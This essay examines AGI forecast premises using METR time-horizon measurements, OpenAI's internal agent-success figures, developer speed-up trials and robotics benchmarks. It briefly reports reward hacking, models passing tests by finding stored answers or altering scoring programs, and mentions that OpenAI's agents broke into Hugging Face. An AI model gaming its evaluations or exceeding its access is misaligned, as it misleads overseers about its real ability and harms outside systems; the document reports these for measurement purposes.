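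METR therefore built a harder set of tasks, TH2. METR estimates that some of the added tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses TH2 and estimates that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and the longest horizons are near a working week.

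A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the two recent doubling times from TH1.1. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. Results on the harder tasks gave no evidence that the fast growth was specific to the old ones.

A rough estimate made with a different method also supports a horizon of about 40 hours, but only weakly. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal capability index to predict horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. Todd's method relies on a relationship between index scores and METR's earlier horizons, so it is not fully independent of METR's measurements.

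### How far off the horizons could be

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that were too hard for them. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimate had taken contractors eight hours or less. The interval estimate for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the test could not distinguish a model that can do most of a day's work from one that can do more than a week's. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

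Adding more long tasks reduced the uncertainty. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the original set and 2.3 times the estimate on TH1.1. But long tasks are also the most expensive to time. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. The harder tasks from November are more informative about the best models, but their lengths are also partly estimated.

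In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much uncertainty in human completion times affects the results. The growth rate hardly changed, with the doubling time moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are much less certain, and an error as large as the typical difference between contractors would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

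An error that affects all tasks equally moves every model's horizon up or down by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the November rate it would put the trend about four months ahead or behind. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler asks METR for data to check whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical professional, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

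METR also averages only people's successful attempts. Those who failed would presumably have needed longer, and accounting for their failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

#### Runs in which the model cheated

A model can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for instance by finding the stored answer or changing the program that scores its work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to rescore them.

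How METR counts cheating can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model attempts sixteen-hour tasks 100 times. It solves 40 without cheating, fails 40 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if it excludes them and 60% if it counts them as successes. With the slope that fits Claude Mythos Preview, these rates correspond to horizons of about 10, 16 and 26 hours. METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and reported three values for the model instead of one.

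Each treatment has some merit. A program with rigged tests is useless to a customer, which favours counting the run as a failure. But a model that took an available shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case the failure is stronger evidence about its conduct than about its skill.

#### People who are new to the job

METR times contractors who are seeing each task for the first time. Someone who had worked on the same software for years would often finish much sooner, so METR accepts that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

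METR argues that the comparison is fair because the AI also comes to the task without background knowledge. That is a good reason to test both in this way, but it doesn't solve the problem for anyone who wants to know when AI could replace an experienced employee. Naam mentions estimates that someone who knows the project may work as much as ten times faster, in which case a horizon of 40 hours would correspond to about 4 hours of that person's work.

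METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They have definite goals, and they rarely require an agent to negotiate with anyone or find out what a client really wants. Agents did worse on the messier tasks even in the 2025 study. Naam used OpenAI's records of its internal research tasks and estimates that the 80% horizon on those tasks is only about 16 minutes.

### Extrapolating to a year of work

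Several forecasts of AGI start from METR's trend and ask when AI will be able to do a project that takes a person a year. Take a working year as 2,000 hours and the present horizon as 40. The number of doublings required is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, this would take about 20 months from November 2026, until July 2028. If it doubles every seven months, this would take about 39 months, until early 2030.

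These dates are for a model that succeeds half the time on tasks like METR's, with task length measured by how long people new to the task take. Meeting a stricter standard requires more doublings. The table uses the same two growth rates, on the assumption that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as large as it was for Claude Mythos Preview. The lower two rows use the tenfold gap in completion time between newcomers and people who know the job.

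| A year of work for | Success rate | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a newcomer | 50% | 5.6 | 20 | 39 |
| a newcomer | 80% | 8.1 | 29 | 56 |
| someone who knows the job | 50% | 9.0 | 32 | 63 |
| someone who knows the job | 80% | 11.4 | 41 | 80 |

At the November rate, AI systems would meet even the hardest standard in the table in less than three and a half years. At the slower rate, they would take more than five years to meet the two standards for someone who knows the job. A tenfold mistake about what the horizon means shifts these dates by a year at the faster rate and nearly two at the slower one, so it matters less than many critics suppose, and less than whether growth stays fast.

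The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR compared several curves with the data up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than growth in a straight line or growth that accelerates towards infinity. It rejected a curve that levels off because the data showed no sign of slowing. This is a fair account of the past, but an S-shaped curve looks like steady doubling until it starts to bend. METR points out that with only the early part of such a curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different predictions of where it will flatten. The time horizons therefore can't rule out a slowdown next year, and evidence about that has to come from the supply of money, chips, training data and ideas.

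It also assumes that one doubling is about as hard as another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, instead of assuming a straight line. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

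This casts some doubt on the fastest growth rates. The best models passed through the easy stretch between 4 minutes (GPT-4) and 40 minutes (o1), so some of the apparent acceleration in that period may come from how the difficulty of tasks relates to the time they take humans.

However, growth did not slow once they were past it. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be under five months. Fithian's result is a good reason to distrust a trend fitted through the middle of the chart, but it gives little reason to return to the old estimate of one doubling every seven months.

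Nobody knows whether the straight part of Fithian's line continues to tasks of 2,000 hours. Long projects may add difficulties that shorter ones don't have, such as recovering from a bad decision made months before. Or they may be mostly sequences of shorter tasks, in which case an agent that can plan and check a month of work could nearly manage a year of it. METR could hardly settle this with its usual method, because timing even three professionals on one such task would take three person-years of work.

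### Other domains

In 2025 METR compared horizons across other kinds of work and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed between domains. Its results page still referred to that study in August 2026, and METR expected horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The more recent measurements, including the doubling time of 3.6 months, are mainly for software and closely related work.

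If the trends are similar, even a domain that is far behind software will reach software's current horizon fairly soon. A kind of task on which AI's horizon is 100 times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software horizon in about two years if its horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or just under four years if it doubled every seven months. A domain 1,000 times behind would take three years at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one.

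The calculation is much less dependable than the one for software because it uses a growth rate measured elsewhere. A domain with fewer automatic checks than software could have a shorter horizon and also improve more slowly, which would widen the gap. The similar trends across domains in 2025 are evidence against this, but they don't show how each domain responded to the training methods of 2026.

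### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November update tried to measure some of this less checkable work by including tasks in which success depends on judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

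METR (2026), in a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, describes a similar exercise called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which uses a set of rated arguments. Such exercises test whether a model can do something researchers do constantly, which is to judge whether the reasoning behind an experiment is good before spending weeks on it. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply here because no program can give the answer.

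Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated the models of the time "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but presumably a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its researchers would want to run. It would also help to know how often the same reviewers would approve a human researcher's first proposal, since most first proposals in any field are not much use.

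The improvement from one rating to the next can't support a calculation like the one for software, because the ratings have no scale on which to count doublings. Going from "borderline" to a design that METR would adopt could take six months or many years. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

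## Whether test results carry over to real work

The tasks behind benchmark scores and time horizons differ from most valuable work in two ways. Each task comes with everything needed to do it, and a program can usually check whether the result is right. A shop owner who wants to lose fewer customers can't put everything she knows about them into a prompt, and no program can quickly check whether the plan is good. The objection to premise 2 is that AI can therefore get better at tests very fast without getting better at work nearly as fast.

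When the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why many people still spent so much of their time writing emails, most of which take less than an hour each. Epoch accepted that people may underuse AI, but looked for explanations mainly in what the systems can't do.

The choice of tasks is part of the explanation. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that METR's tasks leave out kinds of problems that models struggle with. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen badly.

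Automatic scoring also makes tests easier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR's own paper lists it among five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* says that real software work has no automatic scorer and that some mistakes have consequences. The review cites a METR follow-up on SWE-bench, in which about half of the repairs that passed the tests were not good enough to merge into the software. OpenAI's earlier audit of the same benchmark found tests that reject correct repairs, so the tests can be too strict as well as too lenient.

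### A gap in level or a gap in growth

If AI's time horizon is shorter on real work than on tests by a constant factor, its performance on real work will trail its test results by a fixed delay, as it would in a domain that lags behind software. A horizon 32 times shorter is five doublings behind, which is 18 months at METR's latest rate.

Slower growth at work would weaken the forecast much more. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on tests but every 7.2 months at work. A 32-fold gap would then grow to about 100-fold after one year and more than 300-fold after two, and test results would soon be useless as a guide to work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus gives a reason to expect something like this. He thinks current methods probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where software can formally check the answer.

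Only repeated measurements of real work can distinguish the two kinds of gap. AI companies have begun to publish some, about their own research.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI published an update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. Both reports use tasks that staff gave to agents during their normal work, rather than tasks chosen to make a good test. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

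For the September report, an AI classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and did not plot any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a good deal of steering. In the four-to-eight-hour group, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks.

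The November figures are for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's breakdown covers 1 August to 18 October. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives all of the rates below except the one for launching training runs, which comes from OpenAI's own summary:

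| Kind of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

AI has its longest measured horizons in software, yet writing code to serve models is at the bottom of the table. The gap between tests and work therefore exists even within software. Code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system, run fast and not break anything, which is presumably harder than writing a program that only has to pass its tests.

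TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives agents' success rates for broader phases of research: 69% on communication tasks, 58% on analysis and 43% on infrastructure building.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Both can be true, because OpenAI's definition allows supervision and doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time.

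#### What researchers spend on agents

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and use at the 90th percentile rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, eleven times as much as in May, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

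Heavy use shows that researchers find agents worth running, but it is a poor measure of how much agents achieve. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that some of the increase in use may come from more expensive models and changes to harnesses. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's charts, lines of code per contributor rose roughly eightfold while experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Agents may be writing code that doesn't lead to more research, or a shortage of computing power may be limiting the experiments.

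OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's people and 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

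The same staff complained about "AI slop" and said that agents lacked research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing. They said that people had come up with all the core ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra. Some said they had worked out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One had a main idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

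#### How the choice of tasks affects the results

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they presumably keep back many that they expect it to fail. The 46% success rate covers only delegated tasks, so the rate on all research tasks of that length would probably be lower. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output between January and August.

The overall success rate can also change because researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents stay the same. For example, researchers might delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code to serve models. At the success rates in the table, agents would succeed 30% of the time if monitoring were 10% of the tasks, and 47% of the time if it were 40%. In September, OpenAI reported notable growth in agent work on monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of task with the highest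 success rates. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise in the overall success rate.

The figures could also understate how much agents have improved, because as people come to trust agents, they may give them harder tasks of the same length. Monthly success rates for each kind of work would show which effect is larger.

### Naam's case against the charts

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam draws the most pessimistic conclusion from these data. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes on the company's own research tasks. He estimates about nine minutes for Google DeepMind, based on a similar chart the company published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers a single period, so it can't show how fast the horizon is growing.

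Naam compares these figures with what the popular charts would predict. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on Epoch's capabilities index. Extending that relationship to newer models gives horizons 33 times longer than the one he finds at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, had agents doing months-long tasks by now, and Naam calculates that this horizon is more than 100 times too long. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted.

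#### The size of the gap

Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives an extrapolated horizon of about 9 hours. No one measured that directly, but it is fairly close to METR's results. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest 50% horizons near a 40-hour week. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview, it is about 7.5 hours, or 28 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, so the gap is real on either comparison.

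Much of the 33-fold gap may come from measuring hours for different people. METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's systems, adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce the gap to a little over threefold. Naam accepts the tenfold estimate but replies that the gap he finds is larger than tenfold.

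The 80% standard is also harder to meet in an office than in a test. METR's tasks have clear goals, while requests at work are often ambiguous or impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as stated, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But a human researcher who couldn't ask questions would also fail at some of the same requests, and without knowing how many, it is hard to judge how bad a 16-minute horizon is.

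#### Two success rates and one curve

An 80% horizon of 16 minutes seems hard to reconcile with agents that complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. The S-shaped curve that METR uses makes them compatible. Take 2.8 hours as the typical length in OpenAI's shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one. A curve through the two October success rates is quite flat, so success rises only slowly as tasks get shorter, and it reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives a comparison over time:

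| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is somewhat slower than on METR's tests but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly grew. If so, agents learned to complete many more long tasks but became only slightly more reliable on short ones. That would explain why OpenAI reports that success doubled while Naam finds slow growth.

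The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones because they are far shorter than the tasks in either group. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 15% instead of 13%, the implied 80% horizon for that month would have been under 6 minutes, and the horizon would have nearly tripled by October. OpenAI's charts include other task lengths, so Naam had data beyond these two groups.

Agents' progress can also be measured without fitting a curve. In October, they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. Unless changes in delegation explain the difference, the length of task that agents complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

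Naam's evidence that growth is slow covers only four months, June to October, about the time METR's horizon takes to double once. Researchers' working conditions also changed in those months, because OpenAI restricted its training systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI revised its method between its two reports. In September it counted tasks as successful even if a person had helped, but it left such tasks out of the November rates. A chart that combined July figures from the September report with October figures from the November report would therefore show a slowdown even if agents had steadily improved. Naam's comparison avoids this problem if he took both his June and October figures from the November report, which covers the whole period.

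What OpenAI has published is still consistent with either a constant gap between tests and work or a slowly growing one. On the 50% figures, if the doubling time were five months at work and 3.6 months on tests, the gap would grow by a factor of about 1.9 each year. That growth would matter to a forecast for 2030, though the relationship between tests and work would be far from collapsing.

### METR's trials with software developers

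Companies' records show how often agents succeed, but not how much time they save their users. METR tried to measure the time saved with a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in software they already knew well. METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI on each task, then compared how long the tasks took.

The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Some of them used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests. So a model could do well on hour-long test tasks and still slow down developers working on code they knew. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is also a good reason to be careful with surveys like OpenAI's, in which researchers say how valuable they find their agents.

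By contrast, METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers a follow-up with newer models, says that these models appear to speed developers up materially, but that the trial's design has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do them without AI.

For example, a developer might have ten one-hour tasks, four of which take half as long with AI and six of which take just as long. Using AI on all ten would save her two hours, but if she leaves the four that AI speeds up out of the study, METR will find that AI saves her nothing.

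Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. A developer who runs three two-hour tasks side by side finishes all three in two hours, but a study that records the time per task will count two hours for each and miss the gain. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than its raw data suggest. This is reasonable, but the developers of 2025 were also confident that AI made them faster, so developers' unwillingness to work without it is, by itself, weak evidence of a speed-up.

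The two trials still show that a gap between tests and work can partly close within about a year. They also measure something other than a time horizon. An agent that finishes only half its tasks can save people a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot, but it can waste their time if they have to read every line to find the mistake.

### Research without a given answer

METR's tests of judgment are closer to open-ended research than most benchmarks are, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness in daily work, and in both accounts agents are better at building things than at judging what is worth building. According to TechRadar, agents have cut the time it takes to test experimental tools from several days to one, but they still struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks finished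 can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

People may not keep their advantage in judging which ideas deserve attention. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, one of OpenAI's pretraining specialists claimed to be better at this than the agents, but was not at all sure this would last.

### What this means for premise 2

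Systems that do better on tests also tend to do better at real work, but premise 2 is too strong if it means that a system can do the work its scores suggest. If the time horizon on OpenAI's work tasks doubles every five months, it will take about four years (9.8 doublings) to grow from 2 hours 13 minutes to 2,000 hours, the length of a year-long project. On METR's tasks, reaching 2,000 hours would take only 20 months, because the horizon is already about 40 hours and doubles faster. Using the work tasks therefore more than doubles the forecast wait, but agents would still succeed at half of year-long projects within the five-year window.

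The answer is far less certain if we require 80% success. Starting from a 16-minute horizon, the wait is a little over five years if the horizon doubles every five months, and about twenty years if it grows as slowly as the March and October figures imply. We can't tell from the present data which growth rate is right, so transformative AI could look either fairly near or a generation away.

Some forecasts require more reliability and judgment from AI agents than others, depending on who directs the work. If people choose the experiments and check the results, agents that do most of the engineering can already be useful, even if they often fail. Agents that replace the researchers must also be able to judge which ideas are worth testing and whether a result is convincing.

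## Robotics: which physical tasks have become routine

Even if AI agents could do every job done at a screen, physical work such as stacking shelves, mending pipes and washing patients would remain. Premise 3 is that the recent gains extend to this kind of work too. A stronger, popular version is that tasks robots failed at a few years ago are now routine. Company videos of humanoids folding shirts usually show one success without the number of attempts behind it, so they can make this version look better supported than it is.

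A task is routine for a robot when nobody feels the need to supervise it. Five measurements help to judge this: how often the robot completes the whole task, whether it works in rooms and with objects outside its training, how long it runs before a person has to help, how its speed compares with a person's, and how many robots customers pay to use.

Some robots have done well on most of these for decades. Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot software, describes industrial robots as narrow specialists that repeat the same weld in the same spot. They are fast and reliable, but they can't cope if someone moves the part. Driverless taxis can cope with changing surroundings, and by April 2025 Alphabet's Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. But driving is mainly a matter of avoiding contact with things. The doubtful cases mostly involve *manipulation*, which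 means picking things up and doing something useful with them.

### Why hands lagged behind language

In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution has refined animals' perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so the skills people find effortless took the longest to evolve.

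Language models then widened the gap because they could learn from the enormous amount of reasoning people had already written down. Hardly anyone has described how to grip a wet plate, and a written description would leave out most of the skill.

Small error rates also compound over the steps of a physical task. If a robot must carry out ten steps in a row and succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it will finish the whole task only about 60% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. A robot usually can't undo a mistake such as knocking a cup off the table, whereas a chatbot can delete a bad start and try again.

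According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the biggest challenge in robotics is generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Every home is different, so a robot that has mastered a task in one kitchen may fail at it in another.

### How current robots learn

Most of the new systems are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Developers make one by taking a model that already handles pictures and text and training it further to output robot actions, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model in that paper receives three camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and predicts the next 30 movement commands. It soon repeats this with new images and joint positions. Large models are slow, so *Helix*, the software from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, divides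 the work between two networks. A slower one interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

The examples come mostly from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition in simulated housework, gives its entrants 20,000 such recordings, totaling 1,950 hours. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* notes that these recordings contain only successes, so the robot never sees how to recover from a mistake.

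Robots can practice in simulation when real practice would take too long or break too much. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure trained its whole-body controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The simulator varies the physical conditions across environments so that real conditions fall within the range the network has trained on. This works well for walking, which mostly involves a rigid body and the ground, but cloth and liquids are much harder to simulate.

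The newest technique is reinforcement learning on the robot itself. Physical Intelligence says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Its method, Recap, adds two stages. People take over when the robot goes wrong and show it how to recover, and then the robot practises alone. A second network estimates how much each action improved the chance of success, and training makes the better actions more likely.

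### Five tasks from first demonstration to now

#### Solving a Rubik's cube

In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that could turn a Rubik's cube with its fingers. An ordinary algorithm worked out the moves, and a neural network had to make them without dropping the cube. OpenAI trained the network entirely in simulation, varying friction, size and gravity. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the time on the hardest ones. OpenAI later closed its robotics team to concentrate on fields with richer data, and the demonstration did not lead to any practical use or routine task.

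#### Running

Of these tasks, running has improved the most. At Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Six of the 21 starters finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (China Today, 2026) reports that most of the robots could hardly move independently and that operators guided them throughout the race.

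A year later, a self-steering robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50:26, beating the human record of 57:20. ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that more than 100 teams entered, about 40% of them without remote control. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which decided the race. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* reports that a remote-controlled Honor robot finished in 48:19, which became about 58 minutes after the penalty.

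The winner also needed help from staff, who had to adjust it before it could finish after it hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint (ECNS, *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon*, 2026). By August a humanoid had run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's 9.58 (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final*, 2026). Another ran it in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed (Global Times, *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal*, 2026).

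Robots are therefore faster than people at running a prepared course. Few customers pay for that, and a robot that can run a half-marathon may still be unable to pick up a cup.

#### Folding laundry

In 2010 a Berkeley team's robot folded 50 out of 50 towels, including towels it had never handled, but took nearly 25 minutes on each. Reliability came first, and later work has focused on speed and variety. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a humanoid that picks towels from a mixed pile, traces an edge with its thumb and returns any extra towel it picks up by accident.

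*VLA-REPLICA* (2026), an independent benchmark, tested π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, on four tasks. The model succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts under conditions like those in its training and in 11 of 20 under unfamiliar ones. On one of the tasks, folding a towel, it succeeded in all five attempts under familiar conditions and in four of five under unfamiliar ones. With so few attempts, chance could explain the overall drop, but 11 of 20 is too low for work in a stranger's house.

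Commercial laundry is further along. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) relays a claim by Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, that a robot at a dry cleaner's ran without human help 92% of the time. The other 8% is about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could then look after perhaps a dozen robots, if no two needed help at the same moment. That might be good business, but the robots would still need a person to help them.

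#### Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen

*π0.5* (2025) tested robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, in tasks that took two to five minutes, and the paper reports that they succeeded consistently. This was an advance because earlier systems had mostly worked in familiar rooms.

Success rates fall when robots do harder chores in more homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested its own humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed the whole task in 56% of trials. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* describes further difficulties in loading a dishwasher, such as slippery dishes, cluttered stacks and racks that allow only about a centimetre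 of error.

Figure's home robot is still a prototype, since it fails to finish making the bed in nearly half of trials. But an otherwise similar model trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed only 9% of trials, which suggests that robots can learn a good deal from video of people.

#### Making coffee and assembling boxes

Physical Intelligence used a method called Recap to train its robots to make espresso, fold varied laundry and assemble boxes. *Pi\*0.6 (pi-star-zero-point-six)*, an anonymous summary of the work, reports that the robots succeeded about 90% of the time with boxes, and that the method halved failures on difficult tasks and more than doubled the work done per hour. It also reports that the espresso robot worked for 18 hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., while other accounts give 13 hours. In either case the robot worked at one machine in one place,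 which tests endurance much more than adaptability.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports how well a robot recovered from failures while making pour-over coffee, a task that took it about four minutes. At two steps involving the paper filter, the researchers let the robot try again after a failure. The basic model recovered in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other, because it tended to repeat the movement that had just failed. With a small added network that took recent history into account, it recovered in 94 and 82. If other tasks respond the same way, much of the unreliability of current robots comes from a lack of training in recovery, which developers know how to provide.

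### Scores on shared benchmarks

Results from robot companies are hard to compare, because each company chooses its own tasks and rooms. The BEHAVIOR Challenge gives every team the same tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, on the same simulated robot. A team gets full credit for a completed task and otherwise a fraction for the goals it has met. The 2025 results come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and those of the 2026 runner-up from He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*:

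| | Winner, 2025 | Second place, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Time limit | 2 × the human average | 1.5 × the human average |
| Average score, with partial credit | 0.26 | 0.615 |
| Attempts that completed the whole task | 12.4% | 41.2% |

Full completion more than tripled in a year, under a stricter time limit. The new tasks don't seem easy enough to explain the increase. The new model from Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, scored 0.371 on the 50 old tasks and 0.392 on all 100. That implies about 0.41 on the 50 new tasks, so they were only slightly easier, at least for this model.

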